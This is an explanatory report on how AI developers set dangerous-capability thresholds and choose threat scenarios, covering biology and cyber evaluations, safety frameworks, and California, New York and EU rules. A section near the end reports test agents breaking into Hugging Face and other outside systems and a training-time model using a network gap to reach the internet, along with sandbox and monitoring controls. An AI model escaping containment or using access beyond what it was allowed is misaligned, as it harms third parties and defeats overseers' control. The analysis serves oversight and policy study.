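The retrained model did slightly better than OpenAI's earlier model o3 on one biology test and worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The version retrained for hacking failed every exercise on a simulated network unless it got hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or hacking.

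The significance of one of the hacking results depends heavily on the threat model. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the AI model would solve 75% of professional-level puzzles if it could try each one 367 times. That might be good enough for someone searching public software for weaknesses on their own computer, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network would probably be caught long before the 367th try.

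The study could still have underestimated the danger. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training datasets and gave the model only basic tools, and they acknowledge that a better set-up might have improved its performance. They also didn't retrain the model to improve AI systems, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far below the High threshold in that category.

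### How much help was there already?

OpenAI also asked what gpt-oss would add to the open models already available to download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models scored about as well as gpt-oss did before retraining. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. They retrained only their own model, so the comparison isn't quite even, but retraining the others would probably have made the added risk look even smaller.

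This is a good argument for a single release, since withholding gpt-oss protects almost nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. It works less well as a rule for a whole industry. Suppose companies could release any model that raised attackers' success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points compared with the best model already available. Ten successive releases could each add 0.09 points. Together they would add 0.9 points, the figure in the severe column, without any company breaking the rule.

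Koessler and colleagues add that if companies also include in the baseline the models they expect competitors to release, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. They leave open which baseline to use, but insist that whoever sets the threshold should define it. Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for comparing new models mainly with earlier AI models, and warn that this gradually makes intolerable risks seem normal. Wallace and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that developers consider the total risk as well as the added risk, in case a series of small steps leads to High or Critical capabilities.

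A company can use the added risk to judge whether holding back this model would prevent harm. The total risk is more useful to a government, which has to decide whether to act on the risk from all the models together, for example by improving defences against disease. No single company has much reason to calculate the total.

### How much harm would a success do?

The number of deaths per success makes the largest difference in the table. Testing the AI model does little to narrow the range, because the number depends mostly on the weapon and on how well hospitals and governments respond. It is especially hard to estimate for a novel weapon, because nobody has experience with one.

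The assumed harm can affect the threshold twice, because some regulators also accept less expected harm when the possible disaster is larger. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people is

1 in 100,000 ÷ N².

For 10 deaths, N is 1 and the limit is 1 in 100,000. For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is 1 in a billion. The accident is 100 times as deadly, but it has to be 10,000 times less likely. If an AI regulator adopted the same formula, raising the assumed harm from 1,000 to 100,000 deaths would make the limit on probability 10,000 times stricter. (Some laws now specify a level of harm, which settles part of this question for the companies they cover.)

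The time period a threshold covers also affects which threats count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit on harm within 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but note that it would exclude a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The rise in success rate is the easiest of these assumptions to study by experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

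For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

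The AI group looked somewhat better on other measures. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, which suggested that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

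The trial was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. So few succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI models had outscored experts on written biology tests, but these novices got little measurable benefit from using the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Thresholds based on test scores could therefore be misleading, because a model with a high score may raise novices' success only slightly.

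How useful the trial is for judging a worst case depends on who the attackers are. If novices start with a 0.1% chance of success, the 0.9-point rise in the severe column would make them ten times as likely to succeed. Both of the trial's intervals end far below ten, so the trial is evidence against a tenfold increase for similar people using similar models. If a trained group starts with a 1% chance, the same rise would make it 1.9 times as likely to succeed. That is well inside both intervals, and the trial included no trained groups.

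Determined attackers could also take longer than the participants' eight weeks and use newer models. They would probably learn to use AI better than the participants, who had four hours of training and 40% of whom never uploaded a picture to the model. An average over 77 people is also very little evidence of what the most talented novice in a thousand could do, and that novice may be the one to worry about. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

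The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain their own materials or combine the tasks into one project. Their success rates are therefore probably higher than novices working on their own would achieve, with or without AI.

(The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design.)

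### Bayesian networks

Every number in the added-deaths calculation is uncertain, and some depend on others. Jackson and colleagues propose handling this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows show which nodes affect which. Analysts give each node a set of probabilities that depend on the nodes leading into it. When new evidence changes one node, a computer calculates the effect on all the others.

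Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords. They cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in messages that AI had researched and written. Human experts did about as well, while only 12% clicked on ordinary phishing messages. A very small network could have one node for the quality of a message and another for whether the recipient clicks. If 60% of the messages that an amateur writes with a new model are of expert quality (an invented figure), the chance of a click is

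0.6 × 54% + 0.4 × 12% ≈ 37%.

If a later test suggests that the share is 90%, the chance of a click rises to about 50%. Analysts can also reason backwards and infer that, with the 60% figure, about 87% of the people who clicked had received an expert-quality message. A fuller network would include spam filters, the number of messages sent and the money lost.

The main advantage is that people can see which assumption they disagree about, change it and find out whether it matters. Jackson and colleagues also want thresholds stated as probabilities instead of the yes-or-no cut-offs companies use. They offer a method and a sample threshold but don't claim to have found the right limit.

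They acknowledge that there is little data on attacks that use AI, that experts disagree, and that reports from security companies may exaggerate threats to increase demand for their products. They also note that current networks often treat each step as either a success or a failure, which ignores partial success. Someone has to keep revising the diagram as attackers change their methods. A network includes only the routes to harm that somebody thought of, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing scenarios.

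With a network, analysts don't have to choose between plausible and worst-case assumptions. They can include both and give each a weight. But the weight then decides the result. If they think there is a 99% chance that the mild column of the invented table is right and a 1% chance that the severe one is, the expected number of added deaths is

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 45,000 ≈ 455 a year.

That is more than four times the limit of 100, and almost all of it comes from the severe column, which they consider very unlikely. The total drops below 100 only if they give that column less than about a 0.2% chance. No available test can distinguish a 0.2% chance from a 1% chance, so the decision would depend on expert judgment.

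### When nobody can rule out the danger

Since the evidence often supports a wide range of risk estimates, a company also needs a rule for what to do until the range narrows. It could add safeguards only once someone has shown that a model is dangerous, or it could keep them in place until someone has shown that it isn't.

The same data from the trial with novices could lead two companies to opposite decisions, depending on their threshold for adding safeguards. A company that waits for proof of danger would add no safeguards, because the result is consistent with AI having no effect. A company that adds safeguards unless it can rule out a doubling of the success rate would add them, because the interval extends to 2.62.

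Anthropic has used the more cautious rule. The policy it described in 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established whether the model needed them. It said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT Agent model as High capability in biology as a precaution.

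The cautious rule gives companies a reason to test well, because safeguards stay in place until there is proof that the model is safe, and a weak test can't provide it. If safeguards were required only after proof of danger, a weak test that found nothing would help a company release its model. The cautious rule also fits Rudner's argument that we need stronger evidence when a mistake would be worse.

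The rule has drawbacks, though. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate questions, as Anthropic acknowledges, and biologists are most likely to notice. Taken literally, the rule would also never let a company remove a safeguard, because nobody can rule out every possible effect, so the company has to specify how large an effect it wants to rule out and how confident it needs to be. Being cautious is also easier when it means adding a classifier than when it means cancelling a release.

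Anthropic's more recent decisions on CB-2 have been harder. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted in the system card, *Claude Fable 5*, that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. This may be consistent with its caution over Opus 4, since Anthropic could be less sure than before and still be confident enough, and it had revised its policy in the meantime. But the decision shows how much now depends on the difference between helping experts and replacing them.

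Outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1, a later version, probably hadn't crossed CB-2, but they had concerns about the evidence. Most of it came from human experts who tried out the model. There were possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the model might have done better with more. They were also concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of its chemical and biological conclusions.

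A test with three experts can't rule out much. Even if three experts chosen at random all found that a model gave them no serious help, up to 63% of such experts could still get serious help from it, using the usual 95% confidence limit. To bring that figure below 10%, the company would need 29 experts, all reporting no serious help.

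## How do AI companies choose their threat scenarios?

Each leading AI developer publishes a safety framework that lists the dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model becomes capable of causing them. The company writes the list and can usually change it without anyone else's permission. Anthropic, for example, wrote the CB-2 threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, revised it in May 2026, and decided the next month that its own model had not crossed it. Other AI companies work in much the same way.

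### Who approves the list?

At OpenAI, staff write a threat model for each danger the company tracks, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews and approves it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group also judges whether a new model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, but there it can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains, though the board of directors can reverse that decision.

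The chief executive or that deputy appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms. Either can act without waiting for the group's advice. Changes to the framework go through the same steps. The person who decides whether to release a model therefore also makes the final decision, below board level, on which dangers the company tests for.

The April 2025 version still seems to be in force. OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document for regulators. In August the company said it was preparing a new version, eWeek reported. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, its higher threshold. On 1 September it announced that a model called Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 framework. The company had apparently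 not published the new version by the end of November.

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The latest version listed as of July 2026 was 3.3 (Anthropic, 2026). A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve a report only in special cases, such as when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk that other companies already create.

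The Trust gained some powers over assessment with version 3.2 in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get the Trust's approval for the reviewers it picks and brief the Trust regularly. Anthropic's summary of the changes doesn't mention any power for the Trust to add a scenario to the list, though a good reviewer might well notice a missing one.

Google DeepMind has published less about who chooses its threat scenarios. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of the framework and said it would cover more kinds of danger. In a comparison of twelve company frameworks, described below, Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance, against 35% for OpenAI and 49% for Anthropic.

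### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI is unusual in publishing a test for what goes on its list. It tracks a danger, which means testing major new models for it and preparing safeguards in advance, only if the danger meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to the harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for the harm.
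3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused it at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using existing tools, such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to put it right.

Three areas currently meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI places some other areas in "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that can copy themselves and resist shutdown.

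The measurability criterion excludes some dangers for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous they are. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear weapons as a risk partly because of physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, and partly because nobody can study the subject fully without access to classified information. The obstacles are a reason to think the danger is less likely, but the secrecy only means that OpenAI can't test for it. OpenAI plans to consult the American government on how to assess these risks. A defender of the criterion could object that a threshold nobody can check gives false reassurance, but a company could keep such a danger on its list, state that it has no adequate test, and treat that as a gap in its safety case.

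Persuasion was on OpenAI's first list too. The company removed it in 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

The fifth criterion excludes slow harms, even large ones. Suppose chatbots' bad medical advice led 3,000 people a year across ten countries to refuse treatment and die. That many deaths would pass the severity test. But they would accumulate gradually, and health services could probably correct the advice, so the danger might never be listed.

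The fourth criterion avoids a baseline that rises with each release, because OpenAI's main example, the tools of 2021, is fixed.

The first criterion requires that somebody has already described the route to harm. That is reasonable for a list of things to test, but it means OpenAI needs another way to find dangers that nobody has described.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's policy includes a security standard, ASL-3, for protecting the weights of its more dangerous models against theft. Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May 2025, excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone with access to systems that process the weights.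 In its log, Anthropic described the change as "a minor revision, amending a footnote". About a week later, the company activated the standard for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

An AI safety researcher outside the company objected that the change might not be minor at all. Anthropic hadn't said how many employees have this kind of access, and at a company that trains AI models it could be a large share of the technical staff. The number matters a great deal. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. If 20 people have access, the chance that at least one of them tries is

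1 − 0.9999²⁰ ≈ 0.2%.

If 200 people have it, the chance is about 2%. (The figures are invented.) Under the new wording, Anthropic could meet its standard without being able to stop any of them.

The researcher also pointed out that criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account, and doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against organised crime if it wasn't protected against its own employees. This part of the objection is weaker, because some defences against hijacked accounts, such as hardware keys, do nothing about a dishonest employee.

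The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had been about to break its own policy. If its security already met the old standard, it had little reason to change the wording days before the standard applied. The researcher acknowledged that there could be an innocent explanation. For example, Anthropic might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. People outside the company couldn't tell which was true.

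Anthropic defended the change by arguing that theft plays little part in the dangers that trigger this standard. One of those dangers is that a person with basic training uses the model to make a known biological weapon, and such a person is unlikely to have an accomplice inside an AI company. Protection against trusted staff is also expensive, and it might require a second person to inspect every command a researcher runs on the weights, which would slow down all work, including safety research. Anthropic also published the change and marked the altered text, and other companies had promised less security to begin with.

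This is a fair defence of the standard as it applied to amateurs in May 2025. It weakens over time, because the standard has to last until a model reaches the next threshold, and by then the weights would be worth much more to a thief. A thief could also pass the weights on to people who could never have stolen them. The word "minor" is the hardest part to defend, because changing which attackers a standard covers changes its scope, and that can matter more than a page of new procedures. By comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff kept the violent insider on their list in 2003 despite the cost.

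### Thresholds that move when a model gets close

Anthropic has since changed two other thresholds at about the time a model approached them. The first, for AI research, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. Under the old policy, if a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

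Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold. Williams and Freund explain that the remaining threshold, which used to be the next one up, applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic no longer commits to making that case, though its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

The second change, version 3.3, revised the CB-2 threshold "to better track the threat model of concern" a month before the decision on Claude Mythos 5.

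People often discover that a threshold is badly drawn only when a model gets close enough for them to apply it, so when Anthropic moves a threshold at that point, it is not necessarily because the threshold has become inconvenient. Anthropic has also added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, in March 2025, and version 3.0 added "high-stakes sabotage", the danger that a model with access to sensitive systems interferes with how the company trains or deploys its successors. After Opus 4.5, but before it dropped the research threshold, Anthropic had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model.

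Still, when a company ignores the Red Book's advice and revises a threshold a few weeks before applying it, outsiders can't tell whether the change is a correction or an excuse. Anthropic could have made this easier to judge by assessing the model against both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

Version 3.0 also removed nuclear and radiological weapons and all references to cyberattacks. Cyberattacks had never been a formal category, but Anthropic had said it was assessing them. Williams and Freund note that the policy doesn't explain these removals. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these dangers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

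### How the frameworks compare

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, compared twelve companies' frameworks using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the sections on finding, analysing and treating risks, and another scored the section on governance. Two more checked that the scores were consistent between companies. Scores ranged from 0% if a company didn't mention a practice to 100% if it described the practice perfectly.

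| | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

These numbers are less bad than they look, because SaferAI used a standard developed by industries with decades of practice and expected young companies to fall short of it. SaferAI also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything.

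None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for committing to search for kinds of danger that nobody has identified yet. Nine of them monitor between two and four risk areas, and most don't explain why they chose those areas. Cohere is an exception. It left out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models because, it said, studies of these dangers lack mature methods and clear threat models. But Cohere is treating weak evidence of a danger as if it were evidence that the danger is small.

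SaferAI's researchers also fault OpenAI for not explaining why the categories it excludes fail its five criteria. This seems a little harsh, since OpenAI gives reasons for excluding nuclear weapons and a brief one for excluding persuasion.

Meta and xAI scored highest for risk modelling, with 41% and 31%, because they published concrete scenarios. One of Meta's describes an AI system breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help. Readers can argue with a scenario like that much more easily than with a heading such as "cybersecurity".

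Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Because it gives no probability, nobody can work out how unlikely a scenario has to be before the company may ignore it.

The study has important limits. The researchers scored only what companies had written down, so a careful company with a short document would do badly, and one that ignored its own promises could do well. They didn't judge whether the thresholds were set at the right level. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 has replaced. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. Other evaluators rank some companies differently. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind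 20% and Meta 5%.

### Risks that no company adopts

Andrew Maynard, an academic who studies technological risk, calls a danger that falls off companies' lists an "orphan risk". In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), he compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta with the documents the same companies wrote to comply with new laws. (He rewrote the paper from a draft by Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic's own model helped to write a criticism of Anthropic.)

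Maynard's main example is persuasion. In December 2023 OpenAI gave persuasion its own scale from low to critical, as it did for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI included much the same danger, now called harmful manipulation, in its document for regulators. Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation had suddenly become more likely during that year. Regulators in California and the European Union, however, had begun to influence the list.

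He argues that a company tends to keep a danger in its own framework if it can measure the danger, the harm is severe enough, someone can audit the response, and responding doesn't put the company at too great a disadvantage to its competitors. He calls the difference between the list of dangers a company chooses and the list regulators choose for it the "safety differential".

The first two filters are easy to confirm because OpenAI includes both in its published criteria. Competitive cost is more speculative, since no company gives it as a reason for leaving a danger off its list and outsiders have to infer it. Google DeepMind is a partial exception to the pattern, because SaferAI's researchers found that its framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk.

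A company could reasonably argue that it should list smaller harms separately from catastrophes so that its staff don't spend their time on the wrong things. But OpenAI's rules against political manipulation came without published thresholds or any commitment to act when a model crosses one. A company that moves a danger to another document can still say who is responsible for it and what would make the company act.

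### When test agents reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to eWeek, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also reached real organisations during evaluations. These incidents allow a rough check on the companies' lists of threat scenarios, which they wrote before the incidents happened.

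OpenAI had partly foreseen the danger. In its 2025 framework it warned that a model with strong hacking skills that could also act alone for long periods might get round the sandbox, the closed environment that is supposed to contain it. But the requirements attached to this warning started late. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needed safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. Only a model at the Critical level needed them during development, whether or not the company planned to use it. A High model that was still undergoing tests could fall between the two. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions. (OpenAI also suggested requiring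 a report on such safeguards for models that combine High abilities with long-range autonomy.)

The incident also did far less damage than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. A company that considers only scenarios in which thousands of people die may pay too little attention to a small break-in, even if the same behaviour in a more capable model could be catastrophic.

Anthropic's list fitted the company's own incidents less well. Anthropic had removed the references to cyberattacks in February, and the new category of high-stakes sabotage mostly covers a model interfering with its successors. The list therefore has no category for a model that breaks into a stranger's computer during a badly configured test.

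How a company explains an incident also affects which threat scenarios it adds to its list. In criticisms that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin says Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. If a misconfiguration fully explains an incident, engineers only need to fix it, but if the model also did something it should have known not to do, the company has a scenario to test in every future model. An incident can involve both, since a misconfiguration may give a model an opportunity that a better-behaved model would not take.

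After July, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and network permissions and began to monitor its models' reasoning more closely. The monitored work takes about 20% more computing power as a result. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, they stop the process.

The new measures didn't stop the next incident. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reported that on 20 September a model in training used a gap in the network settings to get limited access to the internet, and that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company said it had learned from events in July that sandboxes alone can't contain a capable model. It built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which should help even when a model escapes by a route nobody had listed.

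Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI published guidelines calling for safety documentation during training. They widen the scope of safety cases and cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misalignment. OpenAI doubts that such a safety case can yet be as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become more complex in unexpected ways as they become more capable.

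Anthropic's argument has also become more explicit. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of its numbered claims. The safety case for the imaginary coding agent lacked this premise, and stating it gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge.

### Should companies choose for themselves?

The best argument for letting companies choose is that they know more. Their staff work with models months before anyone else sees them and read the logs when something goes wrong. An outsider who had never heard of a training run with internet access would be unlikely to include one in a list of threat scenarios. Companies can also move faster than regulators. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about four years to turn its 2003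 revision of the design basis threat into a public rule. If abilities change every few months, a list that takes four years to revise will be out of date for most of the time it is in use.

But speed helps only if the company uses it well. Anthropic could widen its exclusion of insiders by amending one footnote, which a regulator that had to hold a public consultation could not have done in the same week. Companies also don't always include what they know in their lists of threat scenarios. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that talking to employees helps outside assessors find their blind spots, which suggests that employees know about problems the official documents leave out.

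The main argument against letting companies choose their own scenarios is that they have a conflict of interest. Each scenario a company adds means more testing, safeguards and delay for the company, while most of the harm from a scenario it leaves out would fall on other people. Anthropic has acknowledged a version of this problem. Williams and Freund report that it rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because crossing a threshold had such burdensome consequences that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. California's attorney general makes a harsher accusation in a lawsuit filed in November 2026, alleging that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet.

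Competition makes the conflict worse, but it is a separate problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that adding a scenario would cost a company $50 million, of which $20 million is testing and $30 million is sales lost to rivals during the delay. It would prevent $200 million of expected harm, but only $10 million of that would fall on the company, through lawsuits and lost customers. The public would gain far more than the company would spend, but a company that looked only at its own accounts would leave the scenario out, because it would spend $50 million to save $10 million. It would leave the scenario out even if it lost no sales to rivals, because testing alone would cost more than the $10 million it would save.

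If every company has to cover the scenario, none loses sales to a rival, so the cost falls to $20 million, which is still more than $10 million. A common rule removes the penalty for being more careful than competitors, but if the companies write the rule together, they still have a reason to leave the scenario out.

Companies have tried to manage the competitive problem in their own frameworks. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic turned several of its old commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that a careful company that slows down alone will fall behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund think this problem is real and that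 an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it won't keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to lower their own standards.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now say that the choice shouldn't be theirs alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks depend on the people who build AI and on "the societies that govern it". OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and say society should decide where to set them. They argue that shared standards would stop careful companies from losing out, and mention that OpenAI's own pause in training hurt its competitive position. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they left open how anyone would enforce the limits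 and what part governments would play.

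## What do laws and outside auditors add?

California, New York and the European Union already have rules that list dangers a developer must consider. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law written for frontier AI. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and the European Union has a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. Developers still supply most of the detail. A year after California's law passed, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and called for mandatory national requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

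### California's three routes to catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
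- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law leaves each large developer to describe the attackers, their skills and their resources in a published framework. Among other things, the framework explains which thresholds the developer uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must follow the framework it publishes.

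SB 53 gives a number for severity but not for probability, and it doesn't define "material" risk. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will help someone kill 60 people this year. Lawyers could disagree about whether that risk is material, because 60 people might die but almost certainly won't.

In negligence cases, courts decide what was foreseeable by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have foreseen, which can be more than the defendant did foresee. If a court read "foreseeable" in SB 53 the same way, a company couldn't leave out a scenario just because it hadn't thought of it. The definition would still exclude dangers that no reasonable expert would have thought of.

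The three routes also leave gaps. Suppose the imaginary coding agent disables a hospital network and 60 patients die. If the agent acted alone, the second route covers the attack. If a criminal directed its every step, it had human oversight, so the second route doesn't apply, and the other two probably don't either. Two separate attacks that killed 30 people each would not count, because neither killed more than 50. Bad medical advice that killed thousands of people one at a time would not count either.

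Legislators chose to exclude from the law any risk that comes from information people can find in much the same form without an AI model, or from lawful activity by the federal government. The first exclusion means the law counts only the risk that AI adds. The second is about who is responsible for controlling the government's use of AI, not how dangerous that use might be.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

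The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's definition, including the lower threshold of 50. OpenAI has also supported SB 315 in Illinois, and Lehane groups it with the California and New York laws as "common safeguards" on which other states should converge. Companies would then not have to write a different framework for each state, but any gap in California's definition would be repeated in other states' laws.

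A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice must always consider four "systemic risks", and must also search for others by considering possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must develop risk scenarios for each risk it finds, but it decides how many to write and in how much detail.

The company then sets acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether a risk is low enough. For each of the four named risks, these must include measurable tiers of model capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin.

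| | Dangers named | Severity | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Threat models, thresholds and acceptable probability |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Closely follows California | Same as California | Much the same as in California |
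| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control; any others the developer finds | No fixed number | Further risks, scenarios, tiers and safety margins |

The Code is the only one of these texts that requires a developer to look for dangers beyond a fixed list. SaferAI's researchers found that companies' own frameworks hardly did this. The Code also makes a company's choices easier to challenge, because signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, which can ask for more information. But the Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies could write equally thorough scenarios and accept very different levels of risk.

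### How OpenAI turned the lists into practice

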